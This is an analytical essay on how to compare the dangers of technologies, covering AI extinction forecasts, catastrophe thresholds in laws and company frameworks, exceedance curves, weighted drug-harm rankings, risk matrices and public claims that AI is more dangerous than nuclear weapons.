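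The smallest figures are the least reliable. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers do not know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. According to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people in a separate survey of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An institute employee guessed there that the effect was smaller among tournament participants. Even a large distortion might leave the extinction figure for AI above the one for nuclear weapons, if it changed both by the same factor.

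The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is especially concerned about extinction. Neither side changed its views much during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already thought. In their data, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

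The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compared the tournament's predictions with the answers to the 38 of its 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI's abilities, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

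This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Participants who did well on the short-range questions were about as worried about the long-range risks as those who did badly.

The surprise about AI progress weakens the superforecasters' ranking. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, but it was 1% on the assumption that cheap AI could replace all human labor by 2070. If their 2.13% chance of a catastrophe rose in the same proportion, it would be about 9%. Nuclear weapons, at 4%, would then rank below AI at both thresholds, and the ranking would no longer reverse. The table is best read as a record of what careful people thought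 in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

The newest comparable forecasts date from May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. In the rapid case, AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

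That survey gave no separate figures for nuclear weapons or for extinction, so it can't show whether the old reversal persists. But the experts' ranking may depend on how fast AI advances. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe this century to AI, which leaves one third for nuclear weapons and everything else. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, and nuclear weapons could easily come first. Some forecasters thought AI would play a part in almost any catastrophe, and this overlap makes the shares harder to interpret.

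The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, although in 2022 superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about AI catastrophes.

### A survey of 272 experts on AI's risks

Five-year forecasts of a catastrophe from AI can look alarmingly high if the threshold for catastrophe is low enough. In a study published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. The experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The researchers ran three rounds in late 2025 using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously,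 read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own.

Experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. The catastrophic level meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to something like democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilization. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching it. These five had the highest average severity:

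| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Competition between developers ties for first on average severity but ranks fourth on the chance of catastrophic harm. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the top four is uncertain on both measures. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the chance of catastrophic harm fell to 12% for both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and it was at least 5% for every risk.

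The 21.5% is about 60 times the 0.35% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point to the tournament's higher threshold of about 800 million deaths, which could explain much of the gap. If AI's exceedance curve fell as slowly as a line with *a* = 1, harm 800 times smaller would be 800 times as likely. The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the tournament's are medians.

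The money threshold matters even more. Hurricane Harvey did about $125 billion of damage in 2017 and killed about 100 people. An AI failure that cost as much would count as catastrophic, as would one that killed a million people. The researchers acknowledge that their descriptions of the top level may not be equivalent, and that a permanent dictatorship might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. In their summary of the scale, the level below catastrophic stops at $10 billion, so it is unclear where a $50 billion loss belongs.

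The researchers warn against calculating an overall chance of catastrophe from the 18 separate risks, because they never asked about the combination and the risks are probably connected. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The study also has figures only for AI, so it can't show that AI is more dangerous than another technology.

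### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Legislators and AI companies have written their own thresholds. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced AI model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people, but amendments changed the law to match California's figures. Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework in 2025 that concerns events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework from the same year refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

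All of these join deaths and money with an "or", so each contains an implied exchange rate between them:

| Threshold | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| xAI | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |

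For comparison, American agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million. When the figure in the last column is far below that, as in the Delphi study, a financial loss can qualify as a catastrophe much more easily than a loss of life. When it is far above, as in the 2026 forecasts, nearly all qualifying events will qualify because people died. Two percentage estimates for "catastrophic harm from AI" can therefore refer to quite different events.

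SB 53 counts incidents one at a time, so a thousand separate incidents that killed 40 people each would cause 40,000 deaths without a single catastrophe under the law. It also covers only harm that arises when a model helps with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developers or users. New York's amended law takes the same approach, and company frameworks concentrate on a similar list. Slow damage to democracy or employment, which the Delphi experts rated as highly as weapons in some cases, does not fit a count of deaths or dollars. The EU AI Act includes broad damage to society in its definition of systemic risk but gives no number of deaths.

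These laws also don't distinguish 51 deaths from the end of humanity. That may be reasonable for deciding which companies have to publish a safety plan, since the same plan should cover both, but it would be a poor way to decide how much to spend on preventing each.

The most important omission is a maximum probability. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk without giving a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One criterion was a *risk tolerance*, the largest risk a company will accept, stated with both a severity and a probability. Every company scored below 25% on this criterion. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them, and several judged their own risk partly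 by what competitors were doing, which could lower standards across the industry.

Farmer's line had numbers on both axes, whereas AI companies leave out the probability. They have some excuse, because they have even less data than Rasmussen's team did, and a precise limit that nobody can verify may give false comfort. But a range of probabilities would at least show where companies disagree. One company could privately accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a disaster that kills more than 50 people and another only 1 in a million, and both could publish the same threshold. California can fine AI companies up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

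## When the measures disagree

Some comparisons give the same result whichever measure we use. Suppose a second chemical plant can have the same two accidents as the plant described earlier. Its yearly chance of a leak that kills 10 people is 13% instead of 9%, and its yearly chance of an explosion that kills 1,000 is 2% instead of 1%.

| Harm in a year | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
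| At least 10 deaths | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| At least 1,000 deaths | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The second plant's exceedance curve is never below the first's and is above it for any harm from 1 to 1,000 deaths. The second plant therefore dominates the first, a relation economists call *first-order stochastic dominance*. The second plant is worse on both expected deaths and the chance of a disaster, so nobody has to decide which matters more.

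A dominant technology can have fewer accidents of one kind. A third plant with a 6% chance of a leak and a 5% chance of an explosion leaks less often than the first because, in effect, some of the leaks have turned into explosions. But its chance of at least 10 deaths is 11% and its chance of at least 1,000 is 5%, so its curve is also higher than the first plant's.

### Why dominance settles the ranking

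Let u(x) be a score for how bad a year with x deaths is. People can choose any score they like, as long as it never falls when deaths rise. If the possible losses are x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in increasing order, the average score is

E[u(X)] = u(x₀) + the sum over k of [u(x_k) − u(x_{k−1})] × P(X ≥ x_k)

The formula divides the score into steps. A year with a leak climbs one step, from no deaths to 10, and a year with an explosion climbs that step and a second one, from 10 to 1,000. The probability of climbing a step is the height of the exceedance curve at that step. Because no step lowers the score, a technology whose curve is at least as high as another's everywhere must have an average score at least as high, whatever the sizes of the steps.

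Expected loss is the case where u(x) = x, and tail probability is the case where the score jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The technology with the higher curve also has a worst case at least as bad as the other's, because its curve extends at least as far to the right.

Some measures can still rank the plants differently from dominance. The second plant has about a 20% chance of going ten years without an accident, so its realized harm could be lower by luck. If it makes ten times as much of the chemical as the first plant, it has only about a fifth as many expected deaths per ton. An analyst who cares about rates should draw the curves for equal amounts of use. Expected shortfall above a fixed threshold can also mislead, since removing the smaller disasters raises it.

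The test for dominance goes like this:

1. Choose matching units, the same period and one kind of harm, such as deaths.
2. For each technology, estimate the probability of harm at least as large as each of several levels, from the smallest that matters to the largest that could happen.
3. Compare the two probabilities at every level. If one technology's is never lower and is sometimes higher, that technology is the more dangerous by this kind of harm.
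4. If the order changes, find the level where it changes and ask whether the decision concerns harm below that level or above it.
5. Repeat the comparison with high estimates for the technology that looked safer and low estimates for the other.

In the Reactor Safety Study's figures, toxic gas releases were about 1,000 times as likely as reactor accidents to kill at least 100 people, and the ratio was about the same for at least 1,000 deaths. Toxic gas therefore passes the third step at both levels, and it would pass the fifth by a wide margin. But the figures cover only people who die soon after an accident. Including later cancers would require new curves, which might cross. The comparison between air crashes and earthquakes fails the third step, because air crashes were more likely to kill 100 people and earthquakes were more likely to kill 1,000.

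### When the curves cross

If two curves cross, each technology is more dangerous by some measure. Moving the threshold of a tail probability from one side of the crossing to the other reverses the ranking, as happened when superforecasters compared AI with nuclear weapons. Both thresholds are legitimate, so more data about the curves can't settle which technology is more dangerous.

We can settle many of these cases, though, by assuming only that each additional death in a year is at least as bad as the one before it. If two curves cross once, and the technology with the longer tail also has the higher expected loss, then it is worse on every score that meets this assumption. Expected loss is the area under the curve, so the technology with the longer tail has more extra area to the right of the crossing than the other has to the left. Deaths to the right count at least as much as deaths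 to the left, so the technology with the longer tail still scores worse.

C, which has a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, ranks above both A and B because it has the longest tail and the highest expected loss. The ranking of A and B remains in dispute. A is certain to kill 1,000 people a year, while B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million, so B has the longer tail but only a tenth of the expected deaths. Ranking B above A requires thinking that a year with a million deaths is over 10,000 times as bad as a year with 1,000. People who disagree about the ranking can at least argue about that ratio.

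### Adding up different kinds of harm

An exceedance curve shows one kind of harm at a time, and most technologies do several. In *Risk: A Guide to Controversy* (1989), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff pointed out that defining risk by a single kind of harm favors technologies that do damage in many ways, because most of their damage goes uncounted. Even a count of deaths involves a judgment about value. A plain count gives every death the same weight, while counting lost years of life gives a child's death more weight than an old person's.

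The usual way to combine kinds of harm is to score each technology on each kind, multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

danger = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_m s_m

In 1984, Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope applied this approach to six energy technologies and found that the ranking depended on which definition of risk they used. They considered choosing a definition a political act, because it expresses someone's view of which consequences matter most.

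Coal and nuclear power can illustrate such a reversal. Coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear power about 0.03, so on a scale where the deadlier source scores 100, nuclear power scores about 0.1. Suppose nuclear power scores 100 and coal 30 in a survey of public concern (these two scores are invented).

| Weight on deaths | Weight on concern | Coal | Nuclear | More dangerous |
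|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 79 | 30 | coal |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 50 | coal |
| 30% | 70% | 51 | 70 | nuclear |

The order changes when the weight on deaths falls below about 41%. A reader who sees only the last row could easily conclude that nuclear power kills more people.

The scale can also cause a reversal. Suppose the analyst adds a third energy source that kills ten times as many people as coal. The new source now scores 100 for deaths, and coal's score drops to 10. With equal weights, coal's total falls from 65 to 20 while nuclear power's stays at 50, so coal now ranks as safer than nuclear power only because a deadlier source was added. A weight for deaths has no clear meaning unless it is tied to the range of deaths being compared. To prevent this kind of reversal, the analyst has to ask how much the whole range from 0 to 100 on one scale matters compared with the whole range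 on another, and ask again whenever a range changes.

### Ranking drugs

The most famous ranking of this kind rated alcohol more harmful than heroin. In a 2010 paper in *The Lancet*, the British psychiatrist David Nutt and two colleagues reported a workshop at which specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and the loss of relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime, injury and economic cost. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100. The specialists weighted harm to users at 46% of the total and harm to others at 54%.

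| Drug | Points from harm to users | Points from harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol came first because of its harm to others. Dividing each entry by its group's weight gives alcohol about 57 for harm to users and 85 for harm to others, and crack about 80 and 31. With these scores, crack overtakes alcohol once harm to users gets more than about 69% of the weight. Few people would give harm to others less than a third of the weight, so alcohol's first place is fairly stable if people accept the scores.

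The scores themselves are harder to accept. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, objected that Nutt's group had measured harm to users per person but had mostly measured harm to others across the whole country, so the total measures neither the danger to one user nor the damage to society. They compared tobacco, which scored 26 overall, with the sedative GHB, which scored 19. Both scored 37 for harm to users, but Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users. If 37 was a per-person figure, smokers as a group suffered about 170 times as much harm as GHB users, yet tobacco's overall score was only about a third higher.

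Either measure would be sensible on its own. Someone deciding which drug to try needs to know the harm per user, while a health minister needs to know the harm to everyone.

Broman (2026) gives a different account of what the British scores meant. In a similar exercise in the United States, with 17 experts, 19 drugs and 18 criteria, some of the experts wanted to score the harm to each user separately from the number of users. Lawrence Phillips, who led the discussion and was one of Nutt's two coauthors, said that experts in the earlier exercises had considered both together. If so, the objection about tobacco and GHB is much weaker, but their equal scores for harm to users become very hard to explain. The American definitions are no clearer, because they describe one criterion as the risk of death from a single use, which doesn't depend on how many users there are.

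The American experts ranked fentanyl first, with a score of 90, followed by methamphetamine, crack and heroin. Alcohol came fifth with 73, almost the same as its British score. Fentanyl stayed first even when the weight on harm to users fell to zero. For the drugs in both studies, the American and British scores correlated at 0.87, which Broman takes as evidence that the method is valid. It is evidence that the experts agree, but both groups used nearly the same criteria and had the same discussion leader, so they could share the same mistakes.

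Adding up the scores is a problem even when everyone agrees on the weights. A weighted sum assumes that the importance of one kind of harm doesn't depend on the level of another. Caulkins and colleagues gave dependence as a counterexample. People can't stop drinking water, but water does them no harm, and arsenic is deadly but nobody craves it. A substance that is both harmful and addictive is much worse than a sum suggests:

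| Substance | Dependence | Harm to health | Average | Product ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like water | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Like arsenic | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Moderately addictive and harmful | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The average gives all three the same score, while the product separates the third from the other two. More complicated formulas can account for such interactions, but they are harder for specialists to fill in and for readers to check.

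Nutt's reply, reported by Medical Xpress (2011), defended a ranking from 2007 but applies just as well to the later one. Nutt accepted that the ranking was imperfect and called it "good enough to be useful". Politicians who put drugs into legal classes already reduce many harms to a single scale, usually without showing how. This is a strong argument for a ranking whose weights everyone can see and change, but a weaker one for printing only the totals.

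A drug's place at the top of a ranking also doesn't show that a government should ban it. Caulkins and colleagues argued that a government chooses between laws, not between drugs, so it needs to know how much harm would change under each law. If one drug's harms could be made to vanish, alcohol would be a good choice, but a ban would leave many of those harms in place and create a black market. Some harms come from the law itself. The American experts found almost no relation between their harm scores and the severity of the drugs' legal categories. But they counted legal consequences, such as imprisonment, as a criterion of harm, so a harsh law can raise a drug's score, and the scores aren't an independent test of whether the law fits the drug.

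Caulkins and colleagues would replace the single score with a table that has a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under a different law. The table would show that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to organs, and that smoking kills hundreds of thousands over time, though hardly anyone overdoses on nicotine. The same kind of table would suit AI, with one row for a model its developer can withdraw and another for the same model after the developer releases its weights.

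### How risk matrices misrank

Many organizations use a simpler tool called a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a label such as "low" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that they were used to assess risks in terrorism, highway construction, climate change and the management of whole companies, but that there was little research on whether they improved decisions.

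An example adapted from Cox shows how badly a matrix can perform. Suppose the matrix divides hazards at a 50% yearly chance and at 50 deaths. A hazard above both lines is rated high, one below both is rated low, and any other is rated medium.

| Hazard | Yearly chance | Deaths | Label | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 65% | 10 | medium | 6.5 |
| In between | 40% | 35 | low | 14 |
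| Rare and large | 10% | 65 | medium | 6.5 |

The matrix gives its lowest label to the hazard with more than twice the expected deaths of either of the others. A dislike of large accidents can't justify these labels, because anyone who ranked the rare hazard first for that reason would rank the frequent, small one last.

Misranking is common when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones. In the example, the probability and a hundredth of the deaths always add up to 0.75. Among hazards that fit this pattern, those labelled low have more expected deaths than those labelled medium, so tossing a coin would rank them better. In its explanation of Cox's proof, the blog Eight to Late (2009) calls such matrices "worse than useless". Technologies often fit the general pattern, because small failures usually happen more often than disasters.

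Broad categories can also hide a risk many times larger than the rest, as *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns. If the top severity category is "over 1 million deaths", a matrix puts a bad epidemic in the same row as human extinction.

People who favor such labels argue that they are simple, need little data and are more likely to be used in a crisis. A matrix does help with sorting when hazards differ greatly, or when the more likely ones are also more severe. But anyone who can place a hazard in a cell has already made a rough estimate of its probability and severity. Recording both estimates as ranges takes a minute longer and keeps information that the label leaves out.

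### Why the public ranked nuclear power first

In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups in the United States to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The groups included members of the League of Women Voters, college students and 15 risk experts.

| | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
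| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the statistics on annual deaths. Laypeople's ratings were at best modestly related to them, according to Cole and Withey (1981) in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*.

One explanation is that laypeople were wrong about the facts. In related experiments that Cole and Withey describe, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They could reliably say which of two causes killed more people only when one killed more than twice as many as the other. A vivid accident is easy to remember, and people tend to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily.

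Experts make such errors too. Kunreuther and Slovic recount an experiment in which people, including doctors, imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Only 18% chose radiation when the researchers gave the chances of surviving, but 44% did when the same figures were given as chances of dying. The wording affected doctors as much as everyone else.

But mistakes about annual deaths can't explain why nuclear power ranked first. The League members' typical estimate for its deaths in an average year was about 20, the lowest of all 30 items. They thought a disastrous year might be about 100 times worse, but even 2,000 deaths would have been a small fraction of the deaths on American roads, so the members must have been ranking something besides the number of deaths.

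Slovic's group looked for it by having people rate each hazard on characteristics such as whether they could control it, whether science understood it and whether it threatened future generations. This is the *psychometric* approach, which measures how people see risks. In a version with 18 characteristics, the answers fell into three groups, which Cole and Withey list as dread, familiarity and the number of people exposed. Dread was the best predictor of how risky laypeople thought something was. The dread group included catastrophic potential, lack of control and unfair distribution of harms and benefits.

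On this second explanation, laypeople were using a different measure, and parts of it are easy to defend. A government has good reason to care whether 50 people die in 50 car crashes or in one plane crash if the plane crash would overwhelm a hospital. It also matters whether the people at risk agreed to the risk and whether they get any of the benefits. People can care about all of this without misjudging any probabilities.

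Dread is harder to include. If fear counted as part of a technology's danger, a frightening film could make the technology more dangerous without changing the machines. Fischhoff nevertheless argued that worry does real harm, because it takes up people's time and can damage their health and marriages even if the accident never happens. That is a good reason to count the damage from worry as a separate harm. Fischhoff also asked whether to count the worry a technology actually causes or the worry people would feel if they knew the best evidence. The first measures the present harm, but the second is fairer for comparing technologies because it doesn't penalize one for bad publicity.

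An analyst who takes the public's concerns seriously should also avoid counting them twice. The far end of an exceedance curve already reflects catastrophic potential. Adding one score for "catastrophic" and another for "dread" gives the same feature extra weight, especially since more than half of the 18 characteristics belong to the dread group.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies this approach to AI. It describes AI as a typical case of a new technology that people feel they can't control, and traffic as a familiar risk that provokes varying amounts of dread. On the older theory, people would therefore rate AI as riskier than its death toll suggests. The study sorts a large national sample of Americans into groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits, then examines how the groups differ in their concerns about driving safety. Sorting people this way improves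 on using averages alone, because if half of a sample rates AI's danger 1 out of 7 and the other half rates it 7, the average is 4, which matches nobody's view.

People's overall judgments of AI also depend on its benefits. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports research on many possible uses of AI, in which people's evaluations depended more on how useful they thought a use was than on how risky they thought it was. A survey that asks only whether people approve of AI therefore can't show how dangerous they think it is. Someone may approve of a use they consider very risky because they expect it to be very useful.

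### Whether "more dangerous" has one correct meaning

Philosophers have studied similar problems with words like "healthier". One person may have a strong heart and bad knees, while another has good knees and high blood pressure. If one were better in every respect, that person would be healthier, just as a technology that is more dangerous by every measure is more dangerous overall. When each is better in some respects, it isn't obvious that any fact settles which is healthier overall.

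One view holds that there is a single correct way to combine the dimensions, even if nobody has found it. Another holds that the weights depend on the purpose of the comparison, so a running coach and a heart surgeon can give different answers without contradicting each other. Kunreuther and Slovic take a version of the second view from the philosophers Dean and Thompson. On the traditional account, probability and consequence define risk and everything else is incidental, just as an eye's color is incidental to its being an eye. Dean and Thompson compared risk to a game. Games may have opponents, time limits or winners, but no single feature is common to all of them. On their view, probability is likewise one feature of risk among others, such as fairness and consent.

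The comparison with games goes too far if it implies that judgments of danger can ignore probability. A harm that has no chance of happening is not a risk, however unfair it would be. But the second view seems right about weights. The meaning of "dangerous" doesn't determine how many injuries are as bad as one death, though a hospital and an insurer may each have good reasons for using a particular figure.

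It is tempting to avoid weights by counting the measures on which each technology comes out worse. The trouble is that this can produce a circle. Suppose three measures rank three technologies as follows:

| Measure | Most dangerous | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | X | Y | Z |
| Worst case | Y | Z | X |
| Irreversibility | Z | X | Y |

X is worse than Y on two of the three measures, Y is worse than Z on two, and Z is worse than X on two, so counting measures doesn't identify a most dangerous technology. The result also depends on which measures are included. If someone added two more versions of the worst case, Y would be worse than each of the others on a majority of the measures.

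A better method is to decide which weights a reasonable person could choose and see whether the ranking is the same under all of them. In Nutt's figures, alcohol scores higher than tobacco both for harm to users and for harm to others, so it ranks above tobacco however we divide the weight between the two. Alcohol ranks above crack only if harm to users gets less than about 69% of the weight. If some reasonable people would give it 80%, the method doesn't rank alcohol against crack.

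In such a case we can say that neither is more dangerous overall, which is different from saying that they are equally dangerous. Suppose we can't rank A, with its 1,000 certain deaths a year, against B. If they were equal, a safety measure that cut A's toll to 999 would make B more dangerous. But few people who couldn't rank them before would do so because of one death. The philosopher Ruth Chang has used this kind of argument to propose a fourth relation besides more, less and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. Others say that the two are incomparable, or that "more dangerous" is vague in the same way as "bald". On any of these views, someone choosing between A and B can't decide by overall danger alone.

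Saying that neither technology is more dangerous also differs from saying that we don't know which one is. If the measures would agree once we knew every probability and consequence exactly, then we don't yet know which is more dangerous, and more research could help. The measures would still disagree about A and B, because the numbers for both are already certain.

Someone who accepts that two technologies are incomparable can still end up worse off after a series of choices between them. Suppose A kills 1,000 people a year, and a government thinks that neither A nor B is more dangerous. It would think the same if A killed 1,010. The government could replace A with B, and later replace B with the deadlier version of A. Each replacement would look acceptable, but after both, 10 more people would die each year than at the start. The government can avoid this by remembering the options it has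 given up and rejecting any new option that is plainly worse than one of them.

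## Testing public claims about the danger of AI

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons in interviews rarely give figures like those for the invented technologies A and B. Before asking whether the claim is true, a reader has to work out which two units the speaker is comparing, over what period, by what measure and on what evidence. Asking what would change the ranking also helps, because it shows whether the ranking depends on evidence at all. Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons should be able to describe a discovery about either one that would reverse the ranking.

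### Claims from 2000 to 2023

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought individuals might be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, which would make a disaster more likely. He also pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, whereas an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can multiply, which would make a disaster larger and harder to stop.

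Joy was looking decades ahead, and expected computers to approach the power of the human brain by about 2030. In the 26 years since 2000, no individual or small group is known to have killed huge numbers of people with any of the three technologies. By the 5% test for clean records, that rules out only a yearly chance of such an event above about 11%. The tools have also become far cheaper and more powerful over that time.

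Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has compared AI with nuclear weapons several times. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) reports that he had been reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines more intelligent than people. Musk was therefore probably comparing nuclear weapons with a future machine of that kind, not the AI of 2014. The word "potentially" suggests that he meant a worst case, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

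In 2017 Musk wrote that AI posed vastly more risk than North Korea, which was then testing long-range missiles. He was comparing a worldwide field of technology with one government. Finlay and Cianciolo (2017), in *We Should Be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is*, replied that a nuclear conflict between North Korea and the United States would kill millions, and that AI would do nothing worse in the short term. They found the long term less clear, so their answer depended on the period. They also compared the deaths a nuclear conflict would cause if it happened with the harm they expected from AI, but a fair comparison would also include how likely the conflict was.

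In an interview that Western Standard reported in November 2023, Musk called AI "more dangerous than nuclear bombs" and gave the reason that nobody can make a nuclear bomb in a backyard. This is the same argument from access that Joy made, and it is not evidence of which technology could kill more people at once.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, chose his words more carefully. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, he said that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reported the remark, but its headline changed "more urgent" to "bigger", which is a different claim. A kitchen fire is more urgent than a slowly sinking foundation, even if the foundation will cost more to repair.

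Hinton's reason was partly that people know how to limit climate change, by burning less carbon, whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". That is a good reason to start research early, but it doesn't show that AI is more dangerous. A government that wants to prevent as much harm as it can with this year's budget might even spend the money on climate change instead, because it has a known remedy.

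The extinction statement of May 2023 called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not rank these risks. Someone could sign it while thinking nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to end humanity, as long as both chances seemed high enough to deserve attention. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay that preferred the comparison with nuclear winter warned that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. That is a fair warning about how people may picture the danger, but the signers compared the risks only as priorities.

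### The argument from access

The argument from access is about probability. Suppose N people or groups are able to carry out some kind of attack, and each has a chance q of trying and succeeding in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack that year is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, the combined chance would be about 0.9%. If 1,000 groups could use some other weapon, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it successfully, the combined chance would be about 1%. If cheaper tools gave 100,000 groups the same ability, and each group's chance stayed the same, the combined chance would rise to 63%.

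But the newcomers may differ from the groups that already had access. If the other 99,000 groups would never try, or would always fail, the combined chance stays at 1%. Giving more people a weapon can't by itself make an attack less likely, but how much more likely it becomes depends on what those people want and can do, as well as how many of them there are.

In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed. Its members later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. People who fear AI can argue that a good technical adviser might have supplied what the cult lacked. Skeptics can answer that the cult's main obstacles were practical and that information alone would not have removed them. Tests of how much AI tools help people with laboratory work bear directly on this dispute.

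Governments that use nuclear weapons can expect retaliation, while a small anonymous group may not, so the group may be harder to deter. But AI can also help defenders spot an outbreak and develop a vaccine, which would lower q for every attacker.

Musk's backyard comparison also needs a qualification, because training a leading AI model takes enormous data centers. But in the same interview, he described a model's weights as basically numbers in a file, and files are easy to copy. The argument from access is therefore strong for models whose weights anyone can download, but weaker for models that a company keeps on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts.

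### Four claims from September 2026

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The heads of both companies then called for slower development. Over the next three weeks, Senator Sanders, Bill Gates, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made widely quoted claims about how dangerous AI is.

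| Speaker | Units | Period | Measure | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | AI and nuclear weapons | none given | "potential danger" | experts' warnings |
| Marcus | misuse of AI and nuclear war | none given | deaths if it happens | atomic bombings, weapons tests, numbers of warheads, Covid deaths |
| Huang | AI alone | up to 2030 | chance that the world ends | none beyond calling the warnings unscientific |
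| Gates | people with ill intent using AI, and nuclear weapons | the present | possible deaths and who could cause them | AI's usefulness for designing pathogens |

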